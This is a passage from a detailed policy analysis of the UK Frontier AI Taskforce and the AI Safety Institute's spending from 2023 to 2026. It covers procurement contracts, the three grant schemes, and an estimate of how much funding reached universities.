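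This was not slow by UKRI's standards. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* gives the median as 195 days. That figure is from a later year, but nothing suggests that UKRI was much faster in 2023. UKRI now wants to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031.

On the keystone timetable, a call published on the day Sunak announced the summit would have started research in early December, after the summit. Even if ministers had opened a call on 24 April, when they announced the £100 million, researchers would have started work only nine days before the summit. A normal competition was therefore too slow to produce useful research for it.

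Grants can be quicker, however, when a funder already knows the researchers. In a written answer on 26 October 2023, Camrose reported that RAI UK had awarded £1.5 million since its launch in June to speed up the impact of existing research. RAI UK therefore had some way to award grants quickly before the summit, although Camrose did not say how it chose the recipients or when they received the money.

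The summit deadline is the best explanation for how the Taskforce paid for outside work in September 2023, but it explains little after 2 November. The Institute's next batch of contracts, in early 2024, again went to chosen suppliers for about three months or less. By then it was preparing for another summit, in Seoul in May, so some of the pressure had returned. But if DSIT had opened a competition the day after Bletchley, the projects could have started before Seoul.

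### Secret knowledge and access to models

On the day the Institute replaced the Taskforce, Donelan wrote to Stowell that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these tests required "very sensitive knowledge" and could have legal consequences for private organisations. She did not say which laws she meant.

To judge whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps amateurs usually get wrong and whether the chatbot's advice on them is correct. Governments have good reason to keep that information from circulating, which is harder in a university that publishes its work openly and has students who come and go.

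A grant also would not have given a university the access to models that companies had promised the Taskforce. Without that access, academics could test the public version of a chatbot but might not see a model before its release or with its safeguards removed.

DSIT's own contracts weaken the argument. Despite Donelan's "only governments" claim, the Taskforce had already hired private companies, some of them American, to study cyberattacks and risks in biology. If their staff could do the work under suitable conditions, some academics presumably could too. Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, told the peers that the Turing was MI5's first public partner, so an academic body was already doing research for the security services.

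Lawrence wondered why, if security was the priority, the work wasn't in the Ministry of Defence, since a similar task force in the United States was part of its defence department. But he conceded that the group he had chaired to suggest projects for the Taskforce had not proposed a defence project, because such ideas were hard to get from a closed community. Outsiders may not have known enough to propose the projects that the Taskforce wanted most.

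But a lot of safety research can be done without secret information. The Institute's founding paper, published by DSIT, set out plans to evaluate bias, manipulation, privacy and effects on democracy. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that releases its models openly, described a public event held in Las Vegas the month before the hearing, where researchers sent AI models hundreds of thousands of messages to try to provoke unsafe behaviour. University groups could also download a model such as Meta's Llama 2 and study its safeguards without asking a company for special access.

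Secrecy is a good reason for the government to run some tests itself or leave them to cleared suppliers, but it doesn't explain why there were no grants for the rest of the work.

### Innes and the company laboratories

Innes had a different reason for accepting that the government needed a new approach. Most of the cutting-edge work was happening in industrial laboratories, she said, so "we cannot do what we have always done to tackle it." Universities could not match the companies' budgets for staff and computing power, and even the chips were becoming harder to get. Her view carries some weight because the Turing, as an academic institute, might have been expected to ask for the money itself.

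The other evidence supports her description of the field. Hogarth put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, so the Taskforce's entire budget would have paid for roughly one. He also said that several founders of the leading companies had left academia to get the resources they needed. The Lords committee found that high computing costs were making research on large language models increasingly unaffordable for universities. Cannicott told the peers that industry was then doing almost all the evaluation of frontier models.

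But the Taskforce was not planning to train a frontier model, and testing one is far cheaper. Brooks said his company had adapted Llama 2 within days of its release, and that for a time the result was the best-performing open language model in the world. He thought the government should also support work behind the frontier, and compared Britain unfavourably with France, which had put €40 million into open-source development while the Taskforce was getting started. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but a university group with a modest budget could do useful experiments on such models.

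Lawrence objected to Hogarth's claim that the government lacked expertise. He felt "a little annoyed" by it because he considered himself to be at the frontier and had advised the government for seven years. He also praised Edinburgh's "outstanding groups". The two men were partly talking about different things, since Hogarth was counting full-time researchers on the government's staff, while Lawrence's work for the AI Council had been unpaid advice to earlier departments, according to a note to the transcript. But the Taskforce evidently thought that some of the people it needed were at British universities, since it recruited Gal from Oxford and got help from Krueger at Cambridge.

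Innes's argument can also support funding academics. If university groups lacked computing power, money or time on a supercomputer would help. Muffy Calder, a former Chief Scientific Adviser for Scotland, told the Lords that academic research on language models needed a national resource with fair access. DSIT seemed to agree in its founding paper, where it complained that advanced AI development was too often out of reach of academia and promised to help academics take part.

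The Taskforce wanted people with industry experience and access to the companies' models because AI work was concentrated in companies. Using that concentration to explain why universities got nothing risks being circular, since universities had fallen behind partly because they lacked public money.

### Grants as UKRI's job

UKRI already funded university research and was spending heavily on AI. Ministers announced money for RAI UK and for 13 university projects, on subjects such as carbon capture and natural hazards, in the UK government's *54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. They had also promised £117 million for doctoral training in AI and £46 million for fellowships. The three sums total £217 million, more than twice the Taskforce's budget, although they were announcements and probably covered more years. UKRI put its whole AI portfolio at £1 billion in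 *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*.

DSIT came closest to stating this division of labour in the Institute's founding paper, which said the Institute would concentrate on research that others in academia or industry could not do or were not doing. Officials who took that aim seriously would have had little reason to set up a second research council inside the department.

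Lawrence told the peers that he was nervous about "all this attention on quite a small investment". He said UKRI had about £7 billion a year, and that public discussion was ignoring what it had already paid for. He named two university hubs that the AI Council had helped bring about, one for trustworthy autonomous systems and one for responsible AI, each worth about £30 million. He was confused that the government had announced a safety summit and a responsible AI hub at nearly the same time without connecting them.

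He had a personal stake in this, having sat on the AI Council, which the government had just disbanded. His comparison should also be read with some care, because UKRI's £7 billion pays for every subject from particle physics to history, and only part of its AI money was for safety. But he was right about the scale, since the whole £100 million, spent over two years, would have been about 0.7% of UKRI's budget for the same period.

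Hogarth never answered the complaint about the hubs, because the committee moved on to questions about the Turing. Seven weeks later, the founding paper partly addressed it by listing RAI UK among the existing programmes whose work the Institute would build on when it studied AI's effects on society.

Lawrence wanted the government to use the academics it already funded. He did not ask the Taskforce to pay them again, and he supported its general approach. His evidence is a strong criticism of the failure to involve the hubs, but it also supports the view that awarding grants was UKRI's job. The research press reported on the hubs in similar terms, with Times Higher Education's *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023) describing the consortium as a UKRI investment that would inform national policy. No 2023 article has turned up in which a research-policy journalist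 criticised the Taskforce for not making grants.

The explanation's weakness is that UKRI's programmes did not cover the same subjects as the Taskforce. One of the keystone projects, PROBabLE Futures, received nearly £3.5 million to study AI in policing and the courts. That research is worthwhile, but it won't test whether a new model can help someone attack a power grid. A university group that wanted to develop such a test in 2023 might have found no suitable UKRI call and no Taskforce grants.

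It could have sent UKRI a proposal of its own, but Lawrence's experience is discouraging. He said the research council responsible for computer science worked well for established communities, but he and his colleagues found it very hard to get money from it in the early days of machine learning. He called European funding "a lifeline". In 2023, evaluation of frontier models was about as new as machine learning had been then.

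The Lords committee also heard, on a visit to University College London, that the number of funded doctoral places in AI had fallen sharply. David Barber, who directed the university's AI centre, called this "alarming". In the response to the committee, Donelan pointed to 12 new doctoral centres but admitted that public money would cover fewer students through them because of inflation and higher stipends. She hoped that private funding would make up the difference.

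Ministers could also have moved money between the Taskforce and UKRI fairly easily in 2023, when DSIT was responsible for both. According to Computer Weekly, the reorganisation of July 2026 separated them by putting UKRI in a new business and science department. The argument that grants are another body's job would therefore be stronger today than when the Taskforce was deciding how to spend its money.

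### Grants alongside hiring

A small grants programme would have needed little work from the Taskforce. If DSIT had set aside £5 million, a twentieth of the total, and asked RAI UK or a research council to run a competition on frontier model safety, Taskforce researchers would have had to describe the problems and perhaps comment on proposals. The other body would have handled applications, peer review and payments.

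If the call had opened on 1 September 2023 and followed the keystone timetable, work would have begun on 1 March 2024. That would have left 13 months before the Taskforce's two-year budget ended, enough for a one-year project. A three-year project would have needed a promise of later money, which was hard to give in September but easier after 2 November, when the government said it intended to fund the Institute for the rest of the decade. Money was not short in the meantime, since DSIT handed back £10 million of the Taskforce's capital budget that winter.

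An earlier call for university proposals would mainly have taken up staff time. With ten researchers and a summit approaching, Hogarth could reasonably have decided that he could not spare a good one for even a few weeks. A hurried call might also have drawn proposals from groups that had relabelled their existing work. These reasons support waiting until November 2023 more strongly than they support any further delay.

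The Institute later recruited staff and offered grants at the same time. In May 2024, when it had just over 30 researchers and was still recruiting, ministers announced up to £8.5 million in grants in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. This was within about six months of the Taskforce's end, and UKRI's role had not changed, so it is unlikely that officials had a firm objection to funding universities. More probably, they put recruitment and the summit first, assumed that UKRI was looking after universities, and returned to grants once they had a team.

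### What universities lost and gained

By September 2023 the Taskforce wanted to increase its research team by "another order of magnitude", to about a hundred people. If a third of them had come from British universities, those universities would have lost more than 30 researchers in a field where a large group might have a dozen. Their remaining colleagues would have had to teach their courses and finish their projects.

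Some of the researchers who left universities for the Taskforce would have left anyway. A young researcher might have gone to DeepMind instead, for example. The university would have lost that researcher either way, but the public benefited from their work at the Taskforce. The loss to universities was greater when a recruit would otherwise have stayed in academia. Nobody has published figures that separate the two groups.

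The longer-term risk is to the supply of new researchers. The Lords committee warned that Britain could not lead in AI safety for long without a thriving academic sector to train and keep experts. A government team that hires people with doctorates depends on universities to train them, and the number of publicly funded AI students was falling at the time. The committee recommended more secondments from academia.

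Lawrence suggested to the peers that the United States involved academics more closely in managing research budgets, and that Britain could do more of this. An academic returning from a year or two at the Institute would be well placed to help.

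## What the AI Safety Institute kept and changed from 2024 to 2026

In November 2023 DSIT promised to keep funding the Institute at its 2024–25 level, about £64.5 million a year, for the rest of the decade if the Institute still needed the money. The funding would come from the government's growing research budget.

Later budgets came close to this. DSIT allocated the Institute £66 million for 2025–26 and, in October 2025, planned £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). This totals the £240 million that ministers had set aside for the Institute in June, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

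| Financial year | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | £64.5m | What remained of the £100m after the first year's budget |
| 2025–26 | £66m | Allocation, April 2025 |
| 2026–27 | £60m | Plan, October 2025 |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60m a year | Plan, October 2025 |
| Years not specified | £120m in addition | Announcement, October 2026 |

None of these figures shows actual spending, and DSIT warned that what it spent might not match its plans. The amounts may also not be fully comparable, because the figures from 2025–26 onwards cover only research and development, while the £100 million included some day-to-day money as well. The fall of about 7% between 2024–25 and 2026–27 could therefore be smaller than it looks, or not a fall at all.

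If the figures are comparable, the Institute's budget shrank slowly until the autumn of 2026. DSIT described the £60 million a year as enough to maintain current operations, but with inflation at 2% a year, the final year's £60 million would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026–27. In the same plans, UKRI's annual budget grows from £8.8 billion to nearly £10 billion.

The six years from 2024–25 come to £370.5 million, about £30 million less than the total Camrose had mentioned to the Lords. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £120 million, which would more than make up the difference. The Treasury said the money was for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards, but did not give a period for it. If the Institute received it in equal parts over the three years to March 2030, it would have £100 million a year in total, the same amount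 the Taskforce was given for two years.

### A hundred technical staff

The Institute kept hiring. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) reported that the Institute had over 100 technical staff, about the size of team the Taskforce had hoped for in September 2023, when it had ten researchers. DSIT also reported that the Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models.

If each of 100 technical staff costs £160,000 a year, including pension contributions and National Insurance, their pay comes to £16 million, or about 24% of the budget for 2025–26. At the same cost per person, researchers' pay would have taken about 7% of the first year's budget. The Institute also employs other civil servants, so its full pay bill must be higher.

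In May 2024 the Institute had just over 30 researchers. Another 70 people at the same cost per person would add about £11 million a year, while the annual budget barely changed. Unless the Institute had been underspending, that £11 million had to come from other spending, such as compute, contracts or grants. Hiring and university grants hardly competed for funds in 2023, when DSIT handed money back, but by 2026 they probably did.

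### Larger contracts and more bidders

The Institute also kept paying outside organisations for evaluations. The table lists eight contracts that began between May 2024 and January 2026, in addition to the £4.5 million delivery partner contract of April 2024. None of the suppliers is a university.

| Supplier | Contract period | Value | Task | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentons | May 2024 – May 2025 | £1,000,000 | Legal advice | Unclear |
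| Deloitte | From July 2024 | £400,000 | Automated tests in chemistry and biology | Yes, 4 tenders |
| Smarter Society | October 2024 – March 2025 | £2,300,000 | Administration of an evaluation fund | Unclear |
| Faculty | November 2024 – March 2025 | £298,630 | Study of threats to models' safeguards | Probably |
| Capgemini | December 2024 – March 2025 | £1,875,000 | Help with contracting developers of evaluations | Unclear |
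| Frontier Economics | January 2025 – January 2027 | £3,000,000 | Research projects as the need arises | Unclear |
| Rethink Priorities UK | From July 2025 | £5,000,000 | Research and evaluations on cyberattacks and autonomous AI | Yes, 18 tenders |
| RAND Europe | January – July 2026 | £348,959 | Monitoring of AI risks to critical infrastructure | Unclear |
| **Total** | | **£14,222,589** | | |

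The total is more than three times the value of the sixteen known contracts from before April 2024, though it covers a longer period. It may also leave out a large contract. DSIT (2025) published a notice titled "5000000" for a supplier of participants for studies of how AI affects people. About 20 of the studies were to test human uplift, meaning how much an AI model helps someone do a task they could not otherwise manage. If the title is the contract's value, as in some earlier notices, the total would rise to £19.2 million.

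The most important change was how DSIT chose suppliers. The Taskforce had mostly picked one organisation and declared that nobody else could do the work. The Institute often used a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that qualified organisations can join at any time. A department can ask suppliers on the list to bid for a particular job. According to DSIT, four suppliers bid for the chemistry and biology tests that went to Deloitte in July 2024.

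The £5 million contract of July 2025 attracted far more interest. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025) lists 18 tenders, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. The British company of Rethink Priorities won the contract, which was worth about 75 times as much as the £66,201 contract that had made Rethink Priorities one of the smallest suppliers in early 2024. DSIT initially estimated the value at £2.5 million, so the £5 million may be a ceiling that allows for later work.

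A strong university group could have done well under these criteria if it had joined the list. It is unknown whether any of the 18 bidders was a university. Suppliers on the list competed for the contract, but DSIT did not advertise it to anyone else. DSIT classified the contract as an award "without prior publication of a call for competition", so a researcher who relied on the notice's standard fields would not see that there had been a competition.

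The evidence of competition is weaker for other contracts. DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) describes Faculty's task as a "tendered requirement" with a deadline for bids, so there was probably a competition. Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* names RAND Europe as the supplier of another contract, which also came from a purchasing system, but DSIT (2026) placed it in a category that covers both small competitions and direct purchases. Local Government Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute appoints law firm to £1m contract* reported that Dentons received its contract under a framework agreement, and the firm may or may not have had rivals.

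DSIT continued to choose suppliers directly. In June 2026 it gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue its security and programme support at the Institute, because the work could not be interrupted (DSIT, 2026). It published a transparency notice six days before the award notice. Under the procurement rules in force since February 2025, departments use such notices to announce that they intend to award a contract directly.

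### Payments through intermediaries

Spending from the evaluation fund is harder to trace than spending under an ordinary contract. The Institute wanted many more tests of dangerous abilities than its own staff could write, as well as research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. It hired Smarter Society, a small London company, to administer the fund instead of contracting each developer itself. The £2.3 million presumably covered both the company's fee and the payments to developers, but the split is not public.

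DSIT (2025) published the notice for this contract on 9 October 2025, exactly a year after the deadline for bids and six months after the contract ended. Anyone studying the Institute's spending in the winter of 2024–25 would not have found the contract on Contracts Finder.

Capgemini, a large consultancy, had a similar role. DSIT (2025) wanted a partner to help it contract a series of organisations to develop evaluations and so "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace". In less than nine months, the Institute had agreed contracts worth about £8.7 million with three intermediaries, including the delivery partner of April 2024.

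A university group could have received some of this money for writing a set of tests without either government website normally showing it. The absence of universities from the main suppliers is therefore weaker evidence of who did the work in 2024–25 than it was in 2023. A doctoral student might have earned a few thousand pounds from the fund by writing cybersecurity tasks, but could not have used the fund to pay for three years of research.

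DSIT's £3 million contract with Frontier Economics, an economics consultancy, runs for two years (DSIT, 2025), while no known Taskforce contract lasted much longer than three months. DSIT orders individual projects under the contract as the Institute's needs become clear. Two years is long enough for the kind of research that university economists do, but DSIT again bought it from a consultancy.

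### Three grant schemes

Universities had better luck with grants. The Institute opened three schemes within ten months, each available to academics.

| | Systemic safety grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Money announced | £8.5m, with £4m for the first phase | £5m | £15m, later £27m |
| Size of awards | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 – £200,000 | £50,000 – £1m |
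| Eligible applicants | UK-based, at universities, businesses, civil society groups or public bodies | Academic institutions and non-profits worldwide | Academic institutions, non-profits and companies worldwide |
| Partners | Two parts of UKRI | None found | Governments, companies and philanthropic funders |
| Awards | 20 | Unknown | 60 |
| University-led awards | 17 | Unknown | Unknown |

Systemic AI safety covers what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, financial markets or transport, as well as what a single model can do. In May 2024, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) invited proposals from researchers in any field. The competition opened almost five months later, after a general election. The Institute ran it with Innovate UK and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), according to the UK government's *Research programme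 to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

The two UKRI bodies handled the assessment. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged those on merit and potential impact, and the Institute chose the final 20. The process was a compromise between the two British traditions of research funding, peer review and selection by a government body.

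Universities led 17 of the 20 projects. Oxford led three, Edinburgh and King's College London led two each, and ten others, including Ulster, Coventry and Leeds, led one each. The three other lead organisations were the Alan Turing Institute, the health technology company Newton's Tree and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

The subjects were also much broader than those of the Taskforce's contracts. Carl Macrae at Nottingham would study how to investigate and learn from AI incidents. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London would look at what workers need in order to spot AI risks, and a group at Ulster would study AI agents in judicial decisions. At Oxford, the philosopher Ruth Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes would study how AI should handle choices in which neither option is clearly better. This was close to the mix of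 disciplines that Harding had found lacking in 2023.

The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the systemic programme as the first grant scheme the Institute had delivered. This is the most direct official evidence that the Taskforce had no grant scheme, since the Institute grew out of the Taskforce and kept its research team. The Taskforce may still have made a single grant outside any scheme.

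Less is known about the second half of the money. Ministers had earmarked £8.5 million, but the first phase had £4 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. That is exactly enough for 20 awards of £200,000. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) lists access to second-phase funding among its post-award questions, so the rest may have been meant for projects that already had grants. No second-phase award has turned up. Counting the full £8.5 million as money for universities would give a figure at least twice what the known awards support.

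### The Challenge Fund

For its second scheme, the Institute stopped using UKRI's assessment process and ran the competition itself. It launched the Challenge Fund in March 2025, and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the total as £5 million. The fund was closer to the Taskforce's interests than the systemic grants had been, as it emphasised misuse, cyberattacks and ways to strengthen models' safeguards.

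An applicant first sent a short expression of interest. If the Institute liked it, one of its researchers became the applicant's sponsor and helped turn it into a full proposal, typically over two weeks. The Institute planned to decide within another four weeks. With two to four weeks for the first stage, an applicant could expect an answer in eight to ten weeks, and DSIT (2025) promised to announce successful projects within 12. UKRI's median for comparable grants was about 28 weeks.

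The Taskforce could have chosen projects by the end of August 2023 if it had started such a process the day Sunak announced the summit, but it had hardly any researchers to spare for work on other people's proposals.

Recipients had to accept closer supervision than a research council normally requires, with regular progress meetings and reports against milestones. The Institute would pay them monthly in arrears, so a university with a one-year, £120,000 project would spend about £10,000 a month on salaries and other costs and then wait for a refund. Most universities could manage that, but a small non-profit might need an advance, which the Institute would consider only in exceptional cases.

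These terms have something in common with a contract, but the researcher still proposed the question and could suggest one outside the Institute's priorities.

The AI Security Institute (2025) set a closing date of 1 August 2025 for the fund. In July it advertised the fund again with the same range of awards (AI Security Institute, 2025), which suggests it still had money to give four months after the launch. If it awarded all £5 million, it made between 25 and 100 grants. No list of recipients has turned up, so the number of awards and the universities' share cannot be established.

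### The Alignment Project

The third scheme was the largest and most international. It supports alignment research, and applicants could come from fields as different as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The Institute's own researchers again helped shape projects, and partners could add cloud computing or invest in companies. Businesses could now apply, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* kept the Challenge Fund's rule of paying monthly in arrears.

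On 8 January 2026 Lord Leong, a government whip, told peers that the project would distribute up to £15 million, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). Six weeks later the total was £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributed £5.6 million of it to OpenAI and mentioned further support from Microsoft and others.

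The rest of the £12 million increase came with a group of new partners, including Australia's AI safety institute and several philanthropic and investment funds. The original £15 million came from the Institute and other backers, including the AI companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and two other British public bodies, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. The amount each backer gave is not public, and some of the total may be the value of computing time rather than cash.

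Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 were shortlisted and 60 funded. If the full £27 million went to those projects, the average award was £450,000, more than twice the maximum under either earlier scheme. That could support two or three junior researchers for a couple of years, which is much closer to what a research group needs.

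Many of the known recipients are outside Britain. Of the three projects the Institute chose to describe, one is led from LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, another from Yale and MIT, and the third from Stanford. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, published by Stanford's department of management science and engineering, also reports awards involving the department's professors. The 60 projects were in eight countries, but the British universities' share is not established, and three examples picked for publicity are a poor guide to it.

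OpenAI's money raises a question about independence, because the Institute tests OpenAI's models and was also choosing which researchers would receive it. But research on a company's products is more independent when a public body, rather than the company, selects the projects. The selection process also included outside expert reviewers.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute and ministers both promised a second round of The Alignment Project that summer. By August, the programme had closed to applicants, and the Institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar one that year, though it still expected to offer other grants to academics. We have found no explanation for the change. The Institute's smaller planned budget for 2026–27 and its move to the Cabinet Office that summer could each have contributed.

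### How much of one year's budget reached universities

The best year for estimating the share that went to university-led projects is 2025–26, because the Institute had a clear allocation of £66 million and most of the work on the systemic safety grants fell within that year. The 17 university-led projects could have received at most £200,000 each, or £3.4 million in total, which is 5.2% of the year's budget.

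The true figure for those grants was probably somewhat lower, because some winners may have asked for less than the maximum and some shared the money with partners such as Seabot Maritime, a company working with King's College London. Some of the work may also have taken place before April 2025 or after March 2026. However, universities may have received part of a grant led by another organisation, which would raise the figure.

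Only upper limits are possible for the other two schemes. For the Challenge Fund, suppose that the Institute awarded the whole £5 million to universities and paid it all by the end of March 2026. For the Alignment Project, suppose that the original £15 million all came from the Institute, that universities won all of it, and that it paid for a year's work starting in December 2025. December is about the earliest plausible start, because the application guidance put funding decisions in November. Four of the twelve months would then fall in 2025–26.

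| Scheme | Most that universities could have received in 2025–26 | Share of £66m |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | £3.4m | 5.2% |
| Challenge Fund | £5.0m | 7.6% |
| Alignment Project | £5.0m | 7.6% |
| **Total** | **£13.4m** | **20.3%** |

Grants to universities therefore reach a fifth of the budget only under assumptions that are almost certainly too generous. Non-profits were eligible for both of the later schemes, and the Institute's partners paid part of the original £15 million. The share was more likely between 4% and 13%. The lower figure assumes somewhat smaller systemic grants alone, and the upper figure adds the whole Challenge Fund to those grants. Only the £3.4 million was certainly for projects led by British universities, and it too is an announced maximum, not a record of payments.

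The calculation excludes the £12 million added to the Alignment Project in February 2026, because at least £5.6 million of it came from OpenAI and little of the rest could have reached a university within six weeks. The money will matter a great deal for 2026–27, because a university could receive a large grant through the Institute that didn't come from the Institute's own budget.

Even the lowest estimate is a real change from 2023–24, when no grant to a university is known. But university funding is still small compared with the Institute's other spending. The contract with Rethink Priorities UK alone is worth more than the maximum for all 17 university projects, though the contract may cover more than one year. The Institute is also a minor funder of British universities overall. EPSRC had £640 million for 2025–26, almost ten times the Institute's entire budget.

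### Design, habit and reversal

DSIT deliberately kept the Taskforce's central idea, that the state should employ people who can test frontier models, and made the team permanent. The team grew to more than 100 technical staff as a result.

Contracting out evaluations was also deliberate. DSIT wrote in the Institute's founding paper that it would support private evaluators rather than compete with them. It wanted a British AI-testing industry, which helps explain why it was willing to buy from consultancies and small firms when universities might have done some of the work.

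Other practices look more like habit. The contracts with Smarter Society, Faculty and Capgemini all ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the financial year, and Capgemini had only 102 days for a job worth £1.9 million. Departments often arrange work this way because they may lose money they have not spent by then. This timetable favours suppliers with staff available at short notice over universities, which usually have to recruit a researcher for each new project. It put universities at a disadvantage in 2024–25 much as it had before the summit, though no minister appears to have decided that it should.

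The Taskforce made no grants, but this did not set a precedent for the Institute. DSIT gave the Institute the task of supporting outside research in November 2023, and ministers announced the first grant scheme six months later. There is no sign that anyone asked for a reason to depart from the Taskforce's approach, which suggests that officials did not regard it as a rule. The preference for choosing suppliers without competition also weakened, but more slowly and less completely.

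Grants remain less secure than the rest of the Institute's work. Its staff have continuing jobs, and its evaluation contracts have followed one after another since 2023. Each of the three grant schemes, however, was a separate programme with its own closing date, and all had closed by August 2026. A university group that had planned around the second round of the Alignment Project would have had to look for other funding or wait for a new scheme of unknown subject and size.
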